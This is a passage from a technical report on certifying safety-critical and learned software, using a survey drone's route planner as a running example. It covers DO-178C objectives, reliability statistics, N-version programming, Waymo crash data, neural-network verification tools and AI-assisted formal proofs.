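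Part of the confusion comes from a second use of the word "deterministic". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report on neural networks in aviation, which found that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". This concerns how well training data represent a requirement, and it applies even to a network that always gives the same output for the same input. The paper also criticizes models that choose their outputs by random sampling, as language models commonly do. Developers can switch off the sampling, but the link between requirements and implementation remains statistical.

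### Does the software change itself in use?

Some flight controllers adjust their own settings in flight, for example to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. Wilkinson and colleagues analysed a controller that updates its parameters when a pilot commands it or when a monitoring system detects a failure. Each parameter can take any value within a range, so there are infinitely many possible versions of the controller. Even ten parameters limited to 100 settings each would give 10^20 versions. It is also hard to tell whether a test has passed, because the correct output depends on what the controller has learned so far, which nobody can observe directly.

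This controller is deterministic too. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, it would behave the same way given the same starting conditions, including everything it had learned. A test in March is therefore sound evidence about the controller as it was in March, but further learning may have changed it by June.

Designers can avoid the problem by giving up some flexibility. In gain scheduling, engineers work out a few sets of parameters in advance, and the controller switches between them in flight, perhaps according to airspeed. The controller therefore switches only among versions that someone has already tested. Wilkinson and colleagues left gain scheduling out of their study because ordinary DO-178C methods can deal with it. Truly adaptive controllers had flown on research aircraft and guided bombs by 2016, but not on any commercial aircraft.

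### Do the development records exist?

Much of the evidence that DO-178C requires is a record of work done during development. A company that buys finished software may get none of it, because the supplier never kept such records or refuses to share them. With access to the source code, engineers can sometimes reconstruct requirements and write new tests, but this may cost more than developing the software again.

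The records for a learned component have to include the data. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe European guidance that expects developers to document how they produced each version of a model, from collecting the raw data to the final training run. Suppose the survey company had bought its planner from a start-up as a file of weights, and the start-up had since deleted its flight logs. The engineer could not find out, even by inspecting the weights, whether any of the training flights crossed a road. Complete records would still leave some questions unanswered. AVSI, an aerospace industry research group, listed among its open questions how to tell whether a training set is correct and complete, and how much retraining a change of sensor requires.

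Secrecy also prevents some kinds of mathematical proof. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that the solvers used to prove properties of a network need its structure and weights, which the suppliers of commercial models mostly do not disclose.

### Which DO-178C objectives fail

Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) surveyed adaptive and intelligent software for NASA in *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*. They linked the barriers to certifying it with an idea behind all civil certification, that developers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a joint statement of concerns, SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE asked whether existing standards are compatible with the usual way of developing learned components. The two bodies later summarised the gap in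 *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides on their planned new standard. Present standards assume that people design software others can read and audit, and that its source code can be traced to intended functions. A design produced by training satisfies neither assumption. Bezzecchi and colleagues report further concerns from the 2021 statement, including whether the training data are sufficient and how conventional systems should handle a component whose performance is expressed as a probability.

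Two of the later analyses examined the objectives in detail. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues covered the objectives that level C adds to level D, for the fixed networks in their sign reader. Wilkinson and colleagues covered the objectives at all levels for their adaptive controller.

| What the developer must show | Fixed network | Controller that adapts in flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-level requirements exist | Met, if the trained network counts as the requirements | Hard, because behaviour depends on what the controller has experienced |
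| Safety assessors know of requirements added during design | Not met directly | Hard to judge the effect on safety |
| Low-level requirements are traceable to high-level ones | Not met directly | Hard to show that nothing is missing or unintended |
| Tests have correct procedures and expected results | Met by peer review | Hard to predict the correct result |
| Tests cover the low-level requirements | Not met directly | Hard to cover every learned state |
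| Tests cover the code structure | Not met directly, since the measure reveals little | Insufficient as a measure of completeness |

Many objectives can still be met. Wilkinson and colleagues thought that separating programs from each other and following coding standards might be no harder than usual. But they found that learning makes the longest running time and the greatest memory use harder to establish, and that testing alone would probably not be enough. The survey company should give more weight to the middle column, because Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately excluded networks that are trained beforehand and then left unchanged.

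Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues reported that they met 14 of 23 objectives directly, covered four by testing the network instead of the finished code, and justified five by the system's architecture. But their table shows only four justified by the architecture, the ones marked "not met directly" above. The remaining objective concerns how parts of the code pass data and control to each other. They wrote that ordinary methods would satisfy it, but left that work out of the study.

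The architecture consists of two different networks, trained on images from different flight simulators, and a monitor that blocks the output when they disagree. This may well make the system safer, but it does not make either network traceable, so the safety case now depends on the two rarely making the same mistake. The monitor requires the same sign type from both networks, but accepts their outlines of the sign if the shared area is at least 32% of the total area they cover. The researchers chose that figure to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, which does not establish how large an error an aircraft can tolerate.

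### Impossible, out of reach or too expensive

Engineers say "we can't verify that" about obstacles of very different kinds, and a manager who hears it should ask which kind is meant.

A few verification problems are impossible to solve even in principle. Clark and colleagues discuss hybrid systems, which combine switching software with continuous motion. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will ever reach an unsafe state, even when each quantity changes only at one of two constant rates. This result rules out a single method that works for all hybrid systems, but engineers need only an argument for the particular system they are approving. The drone's autopilot, for example, is a hybrid system because it switches between holding position, returning home and landing while the aircraft moves continuously, and engineers regularly approve autopilots. Software that keeps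 learning has a limit that is harder to get around. Nobody can check in advance what it will learn from events that have not happened, so designers can only restrict what it is able to learn.

Most of the planner's difficulties are beyond present methods but not known to be impossible to solve. Nobody has proved that weights are untraceable or that a useful measure of coverage cannot exist. Proving properties of networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method may take exponentially longer as the network grows. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit of such methods at a few thousand neurons, though better methods may raise it. Trying every 100 by 100 image is also possible in principle, because the number of images is finite, but no better method will ever make it practical.

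A company can overcome other obstacles by spending money. It can reconstruct lost records, give up processor speed for repeatable arithmetic, buy access to a supplier's weights, and repeat the verification each time someone retrains the network. It may reasonably decide that none of this is worth the expense. It should then record the software as unverified by choice, because a competitor with a larger budget might verify the same program.

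### The drone's autopilot and planner

| Question | Autopilot | Route planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the requirement complete? | Yes, for its stated tasks | Yes for staying inside the permitted area, no for choosing a good route |
| Are the parts traceable? | Yes | No |
| Can testers group the inputs? | Yes | No known groups, but few enough inputs to check on a grid |
| Is the behaviour repeatable? | Yes | Yes, if the order of arithmetic is fixed |
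| Does it change itself in use? | No | No |
| Do the records exist? | Yes, from the manufacturer | Only if the company kept its data and training history |

The answers for the autopilot depend on its manufacturer's records being as good as the company believes, and on the autopilot doing only the tasks those records cover. If the company later wants the autopilot to land on a moving truck, the engineer has to start again from the first row.

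The planner's lack of traceability is enough to keep it from level B. Level C or D can be enough for sign readers and advisory tools, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European regulator will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B. The grid check is still useful, because the hazardous rating came from waypoints outside the permitted area, and the requirement to stay inside that area is easy to write down. At one waypoint a second, the planner's limit of one bad waypoint in 20 million hours is one in 72 billion waypoints. If flights visited all 36 billion grid points equally often, a single bad point would come up about twice in that time, which exceeds the limit. Ten hours of computing could therefore rule out the planner as the only protection for the road, but a clean result would not be enough to approve it.

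## Working out what testing can show

The survey company's planner has flown 300 hours without an incident, but the company wants it to send the drone outside the permitted area at most once in 20 million hours. The safety engineer needs to know what rate the 300 hours support and how much flying would support the rate the company wants, and can calculate both with the same short formula.

### The test-time formula

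Suppose software fails at random, at an average rate of λ per hour. Its chance of getting through one hour without failing is about 1 − λ, so its chance of getting through T hours is (1 − λ)^T, which is almost exactly e^(−λT) when λ is small. A clean test might mean that the software is good or that bad software was lucky. The tester therefore makes the test long enough that software failing at the limit λ would survive it with only a small probability, α:

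e^(−λT) = α, so T = −ln(α)/λ

The confidence is 1 − α, so for 95% confidence α is 0.05, and −ln(0.05) is about 3. To support a rate of one failure in 1,000 hours, a company needs about 3,000 hours without a failure.

If the software fails once during the test, the tester has to count the probability that bad software would fail once as well as the probability that it would not fail at all. The equation becomes e^(−λT)(1 + λT) = 0.05, and λT rises from 3.00 to 4.74. The table applies both figures to the FAA's limits for each severity class.

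| Class | Highest rate per flight hour | Test hours with no failure | Test hours with one failure | No-failure test on one vehicle running nonstop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 4 months |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 342,000 years |

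The drone's boundary limit is in the hazardous row. With 20 drones each flying 1,000 hours a year, the company would need 1,500 years to fly the required 30 million hours, and 3,000 years for the planner's stricter limit of one in 20 million. Even 50% confidence in the hazardous limit would still take 6.9 million hours, or nearly 350 years.

The formula can also be rearranged to find the failure rate that the trial flights support. Dividing 3 by their 300 hours gives 0.01, or no more than one failure per 100 hours. The limit for hazardous failures is 100,000 times stricter.

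A good planner could also fail this test. One that exactly met the hazardous limit would have a 5% chance of flying 30 million hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate would need to be about 28 times lower than the limit.

### Why debugging does not close the gap

Two 1993 papers argued that testing cannot demonstrate very high software reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, a stricter requirement than the FAA's. They calculated that, at that rate, one copy of the software would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce a failure.

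Developers usually fix each bug as it appears, however, so the program improves during testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this improvement using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

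Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and fixing a program improves it more slowly over time. Developers tend to find and remove the bugs that cause frequent failures first. The remaining bugs take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total test time after 40 failures, and only 1/70 after 130. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

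Neither paper shows that such reliable software cannot exist. Littlewood and Strigini accept that good developers might produce it, but think nobody would know until it had been in service for a very long time. DO-178C leaves out reliability figures, but IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, includes them and highly recommends statistical testing at its top level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also acknowledges that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

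Littlewood and Strigini's more practical suggestion is to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. On the drone, if a separate boundary guard failed at most once in 10,000 times it was needed, the planner could send a bad waypoint once in 1,000 hours and the pair would still meet the limit of one in 10 million hours. The company could test the planner to that level with 3,000 failure-free hours, less than two months' flying for its fleet, and the guard with about 30,000 successful interventions.

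But the engineer may multiply the two rates only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the planner does.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Engineers multiply failure rates like this in N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same requirements, the vehicle runs all the versions at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion.

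Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

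Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But the others tended to fail on the same inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

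Some students had made the same mistake. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Programs can also fail together without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in a million. If their failures are independent only among the hard inputs, both fail on one in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

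Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem, and their programs were short, at no more than about 1,000 lines. The student with the most experience of real-time programming also made several of the shared mistakes, so inexperience does not fully explain them.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Their 48 accepted programs, written in three languages with models from several companies, failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but with independent failures the average for a group of three would have been below one.

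Writing separate versions is therefore a reasonable way to improve software, but it is poor proof that the software is good enough. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and versions fail together once in 10 million. A company could test them for 100 years, see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they fail independently. It would then calculate a joint failure rate of about three in 10 billion hours, when the true rate was over 300 times higher. To rule out this error, it would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

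### Conditions behind the formula

Even the modest result of one failure per 100 hours holds only under certain conditions, and trial flights easily break them.

The tests must resemble real use. Suppose the company flew most of its 300 hours on calm summer mornings, but its customers want surveys in October. Both are within the operational design domain, but the planner will encounter strong winds far more often in service than in the trials. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

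The tests must also be independent. Because the planner's behaviour is repeatable, 600 half-hour flights over one quarry in similar wind are close to one test repeated 600 times. Counting waypoints instead of hours would not help, since successive waypoints are not independent tests either.

The software must stay the same throughout testing. Strictly, retraining the planner produces new software with no flying hours, though the company may be able to argue that some of the earlier hours should still count. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program.

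Finally, someone has to notice the failures. A waypoint on the far side of the road is easy to find in a log, while one that was legal but left too little battery for a headwind might go unnoticed on 50 flights.

### Simulating the missing hours

The company could simulate the hours it cannot fly. Butler and Finelli saw little hope of testing flight controls faster than real time, because such programs usually needed all the speed their computers had. The planner needs much less computing power. A computer that can evaluate it a million times a second could produce the 108 billion waypoints of a 30-million-hour test in 30 hours. Simulating the wind and the drone's motion as well would take longer, but the company can rent more computers.

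It is hard to know whether the simulator is right. Suppose the quarry wall sometimes reflects GPS signals and shifts the drone's measured position by 40 metres. If nobody put reflections into the simulator, 30 million simulated hours will contain none, and the planner will pass. To use the result, the engineer has to believe that the simulator leaves out nothing that would cause a failure more than once in 10 million real hours. Comparing the simulator with the 300 hours of real flight will expose only differences that show up at least every 100 hours or so. Some parts of the simulator can be checked against more data, such as decades of wind records, but those records do not show how the wind, the sensors and the planner affect each other.

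Simulation is more reliable for finding failures than for counting them. One method for finding them is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 and used on ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system developed for the FAA. An ordinary simulation draws random values for things like sensor noise and the movements of the other aircraft, but in adaptive stress testing a search algorithm chooses these values. It scores each simulated encounter on how close the aircraft came to colliding and how probable the chosen values were, then uses the scores to guide its next choices. The search therefore moves towards the most likely ways a collision could happen, and engineers can study the encounters it finds.

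For the drone, the algorithm could choose gusts and GPS errors that push the route towards the road. Like the grid check, this could rule out the planner as the road's only protection. But a search that finds no failures does not provide a failure rate, because it may have missed some, and its estimates of what is likely come from the simulator. Zheng and colleagues similarly want testing of learned systems to discover failures and help engineers set the thresholds for run-time monitors.

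### Weighting rare conditions

Importance sampling estimates the failure rate with far fewer simulated flights than ordinary random sampling. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common in simulation than in real flights, then reduces the weight of each failure to compensate. If p is the real probability of the conditions on a flight and q is their probability in the test, each failure counts as p/q of a failure.

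Suppose a severe gust occurs on one flight in 100,000, and the planner leaves the permitted area on 1% of those flights. The true rate is one failure in 10 million flights, so ordinary simulation would need about 10 million flights to produce one. If the tester puts a severe gust into half of 10,000 simulated flights, about 50 will fail. Each counts as (1/100,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/50,000 of a failure, and

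50 × 1/50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 10 million.

The tester gets the right answer with a thousandth of the flights, as long as the gust figure is right. If severe gusts occur on one flight in 10,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The tester also has to know which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the planner also fails on one calm flight in a million, for an unrelated reason. The 5,000 calm flights in the test would almost certainly include no such failure, and the true rate would be 11 times the estimate.

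### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The test-time formula treats the planner as if nobody knew anything about it before the first flight. Bayesian statistics lets the engineer start with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and update it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini use a prior with two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the software survives another t hours is

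((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

Their version of complete ignorance is a = 1 and b = 0, which gives the planner a 50% chance of surviving another 300 hours, as long as it has already flown. With a = 1 and some earlier evidence, it has a 50% chance of surviving another b + 300 hours, so b acts like extra hours already flown. To be 50% sure that the planner will last another 10 million hours, the engineer needs b to be 9,999,700, so nearly all the confidence would come from the belief the engineer started with.

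Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer's record, an obvious source for such a belief, can give it little support. If nothing else is known about a method and it has succeeded on all n past projects, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in eight projects therefore leave a one in ten chance of failure on the next, and this assumes that someone could tell that the eight earlier products had met their targets.

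A strong argument that the software has no relevant fault at all would be worth more. Suppose other evidence makes the engineer 90% sure that the planner can never send a waypoint outside the area, and the alternative is a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours. After 300 hours without a fault, the engineer's confidence rises only to 90.3%. This Bayesian calculation is sound, and it summarizes what the company knows more fairly than the 300 hours alone. It also shows that more trial flights would raise the figure slowly.

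### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best example of software whose operation produces usable statistics, because human drivers crash often enough for comparison. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the test-time formula to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

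The death rate from human driving has changed little since 2014, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles over that period. Driverless mileage has grown enormously, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published figures, except for the expected deaths, which are calculated from the national rate.

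| Harm | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Enough data to tell? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | Yes |
| Crash in which any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | Yes |
| Crash that injured a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | Yes |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | Yes |
| Head-on crash in which any airbag deployed | 13 | 9 | No |
| Death | 3 or 4 | Not reported separately | No |

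Three serious crashes is a small number, but it is compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine over the same distance, still far below 58. Deaths are harder to judge because human drivers would be expected to have only three or four over that distance, and even a fleet twice as safe could easily match them by chance. The mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure assumed no deaths, and in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco killed a man when it hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes.

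Other researchers have also found large reductions, though some are smaller. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites an analysis by Teoh and colleagues that found driverless Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. An insurance comparison in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) shows 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

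Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than safer driving. About half of the driverless cars in Jang's crash data had no passengers, so there was nobody inside to hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes injured someone. It cannot explain why crashes that set off Waymo's airbags were 95% rarer than expected, because those airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

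The formula's conditions also limit what the comparison covers. It leaves out freeways, and none of the five cities has much snow. It combines many versions of the software, so it is better evidence of Waymo's past record than of how the current version drives. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Including them is reasonable for measuring the effect on road safety, but it means Waymo has not shown that it is better than a sober, attentive driver.

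At an average of 25 mph, Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours, roughly a third of what the drone company would need for its hazardous limit. Those miles are enough to measure injury crashes because human drivers have one about every 265,000 miles in these areas, or every 11,000 hours at that speed. Waymo collected this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads, so it had to decide the cars were safe enough before the first driverless trip, when none of these statistics existed. It still uses a separate safety case to make that decision for new software.

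## Working out what proof and training evidence can show

The survey company cannot fly enough hours to show that the planner keeps the drone off the road, and simulated hours are only as reliable as the simulator. A mathematical proof needs no flight hours and covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody would think to test. The company can also offer evidence of how it trained the planner and on what data, and European regulators are developing a formal process for such evidence. The safety engineer needs to know how much either kind of evidence would help the planner reach level B.

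### Proving a property of a small network

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose the output must never exceed 1. Testing can't settle this, because there are infinitely many inputs.

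Interval bounds, the proof method that takes the least computation, pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the method does not account for the two ReLUs never both being positive.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU gives zero, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first ReLU gives zero, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

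One split was enough here, but a network with n ReLUs may need up to 2ⁿ cases, since each ReLU can be on or off. Ten ReLUs give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Verification tools avoid most of these splits by using tighter bounds. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

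which proves the requirement with no splits. A narrow range of inputs also helps. If x₁ is between 0.8 and 0.9 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.2, the first ReLU is always on and the second always off, so there is nothing to split. A proof about a tiny range can therefore be easy even for an enormous network, while a proof about a wide range can be hard for a small one.

### The ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype used 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which together took less than 3 megabytes and replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores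 five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Engineers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

The Reluplex program searches for an input that breaks the property. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds. It delays splitting on a ReLU for as long as it can, and often had to split on only about a tenth of them.

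Verification was still slow. One property required the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a fixed limit (a low score is good) when an intruder is far away and much slower. Proving this for 41 networks took more than four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits. The attempts on the other four networks timed out.

Reluplex also found inputs that broke the properties. One showed that a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to correct the network by retraining it. Thirty-five networks broke another property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored option when the intruder is far away and slow. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when that advice was to turn. Reluplex found the violation, but people had to decide whether the network or the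 requirement was wrong.

### What verification tools could prove by 2026

Researchers have held an annual contest for these tools since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the 116-second limit per case. On the property that had taken Reluplex days, the tool PyRAT needed less than three seconds per network, partly because it ran on newer hardware.

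The table shows the most cases that any one tool settled in six of the contest's problem sets.

| Networks | Size | Property | Cases settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | Ten rules about the advice | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Aircraft taxiing controllers | 203,000 | Output stays close to a simpler formula | 60 of 60 | 59 | 1 |
| Classifiers of indoor objects | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Label survives a camera movement of about 0.01 mm or a tiny rotation | 99 of 100 | 93 | 6 |
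| VGG-16, a general image classifier | 138 million | Label survives slight changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 of 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Classifiers trained to resist small changes | 7 layers | Label survives changes of 1 to 8 brightness levels out of 255 | 38 of 60 | 27 | 11 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels | 36 of 45 | 0 | 36 |

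These results go far beyond the few thousand neurons that *Bounding the Black Box* gave as the practical limit for exact methods, but mostly where the range of inputs is tiny. The traffic-sign readers are about a hundredth the size of VGG-16, and no tool proved a single property of them. The best of them reads German signs correctly 96% of the time. (The set of seven-layer classifiers is hard by design, since its creator included cases that the leading tool had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.)

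The tools have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent. But the contest does not independently check most proofs, and accepts a proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. A tool called SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs and searches for extremes, reported 115 ACAS Xu properties as proved and lost no points, though its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an engineer should run at least two unrelated tools.

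Rounding is another source of error. Many tools work with exact numbers, while the computer on the vehicle rounds after each step, so a result very close to a limit could fall on either side of it. A developer can allow for this by proving slightly more than necessary, for example that every waypoint lies at least a metre inside the boundary.

### Why a robustness proof does not show that the aircraft was seen

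Most of the contest's image problems concern local robustness. Katz and colleagues define a network as locally robust at an input, for a margin δ, if it gives the same label to every input whose values each differ from the original's by at most δ.

Suppose a camera photographs a distant aircraft that is four pixels wide and has a brightness of 90 against a sky of 200. A proof with a margin of two brightness levels covers a little sensor noise. But if the aircraft moves one pixel to the left, the pixels at its edges change by 110 levels, and the proof no longer applies. The indoor-object proofs in the table are similarly narrow, because a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 0.01 mm in less than a millionth of a second.

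The definition also doesn't require the network's answer to be correct. A network that always answers "no aircraft" is robust for every image and every margin. If a better network misses the aircraft in the original photograph, a robustness proof shows only that it will also miss it in all nearly identical photographs. Someone still has to label each photograph and check the network's answer against the label, so a thousand robustness proofs amount to a thousand tests with a small margin around each.

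Larger margins reduce accuracy. In the seven-layer set, a network trained to resist changes of 2 brightness levels labelled 84% of test images correctly, while one of the same design trained to resist changes of 8 levels labelled 57% correctly.

Joining the taxiing controller to a second network makes it possible to prove a property closer to what an engineer wants. The second network generates camera images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that stand for other variation in the scene, so the property can cover a range of aircraft positions instead of a range of pixel values. But the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, which excludes a puddle across the centreline if the network never learned to draw one.

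### A proof for the drone's planner

The planner is a much better candidate for proof than a camera system. Like an ACAS Xu network, it takes five numbers with plain meanings, and its most important requirement is easy to write down. For every position in the permitted area, every battery charge and every wind below 10 metres per second, the next waypoint must lie inside the area. If the planner is about as large as an ACAS Xu network and the boundary has a simple shape, current tools could probably prove or disprove this in minutes. A proof would also cover the inputs between the 36 billion grid points, and for this requirement it would be stronger evidence than 30 million hours of flight.

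The proof alone would not be enough for level B. The engineer still could not trace the weights to low-level requirements, and the regulator would have to agree to accept the proof instead. The proof would cover the network as trained, so a memory fault that changed a weight in flight could still produce a bad waypoint. A wind of 12 metres per second would be outside the proven range. A GPS error could carry the drone over the road even if every waypoint was legal. The company would have to run the proof again after each retraining. No tool can prove that the planner chooses good routes until someone defines a good route precisely.

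### AI-written proofs of ordinary code

Developers can also prove that hand-written code meets its specification, but few have done so because of the cost. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification of seL4, the small core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that, for most systems, bugs are expected to cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs.

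To prove a program correct, an engineer writes a specification in precise logic. A tool then works out a list of statements, called proof obligations, that must all be true if the code meets the specification. The four MC/DC tests could miss the "but not both" mistake in the drone's return-home rule, but a proof would expose it, because the obligation covers all eight combinations of conditions.

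Language models can now write many of these proofs. Their mistakes matter less here than in most work, because a checking program rejects any proof with a faulty step, and the model can try again.

*APAS-VERUS* (Milnes, 2026) describes using AI to write 121 versions of textbook algorithms, 81 of them parallel, and then verifying them all. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study by Tobias Philipp in which a supervised coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, and a checker confirmed 49,280 proof obligations. Supervising the agent took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying the code by hand would have. At that ratio, seL4's 20 person-years would shrink to 6 to 12 person-months, although nobody has shown that the ratio carries over to other projects.

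AI may also reduce the work of keeping proofs up to date. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, considers this one of the most laborious parts of formal proof, because a small change to a program can break proofs in many other places. Language models are well suited to repairs spread over many files.

The savings had not yet made proof routine. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis from May, found that verified code was still so expensive that it was rare in production. In slides from June, the developers of Lean (2026), a widely used proof system, acknowledged that generating proof obligations from code inside such systems had not yet scaled. Philipp and Milnes reported slightly later results, and both used languages with their own verification tools, which may explain much of the difference. By late 2026, AI had greatly reduced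 the cost of proof for some kinds of software, but there was no comparable evidence for a complete avionics system.

Cheaper proof helps the drone company mainly with the autopilot and other code that people or coding agents write line by line. If a supplier has lost its test records but provides the source code, the company may now be able to afford to write its own specification and prove that the code meets it.

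The specification remains the weak point. Proof failed to catch several critical defects in the project that Vaughan describes. *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, wal.sh's notes on a conference talk, explains that the agents prove code against specifications that people wrote, and that if an agent also writes the specification and nobody validates it, the proof does not show that the software is correct. A proof that MCAS met its requirements would have succeeded. Making code easier to prove also does little to verify the planner, whose behaviour comes from its weights.

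### EASA's W-shaped process

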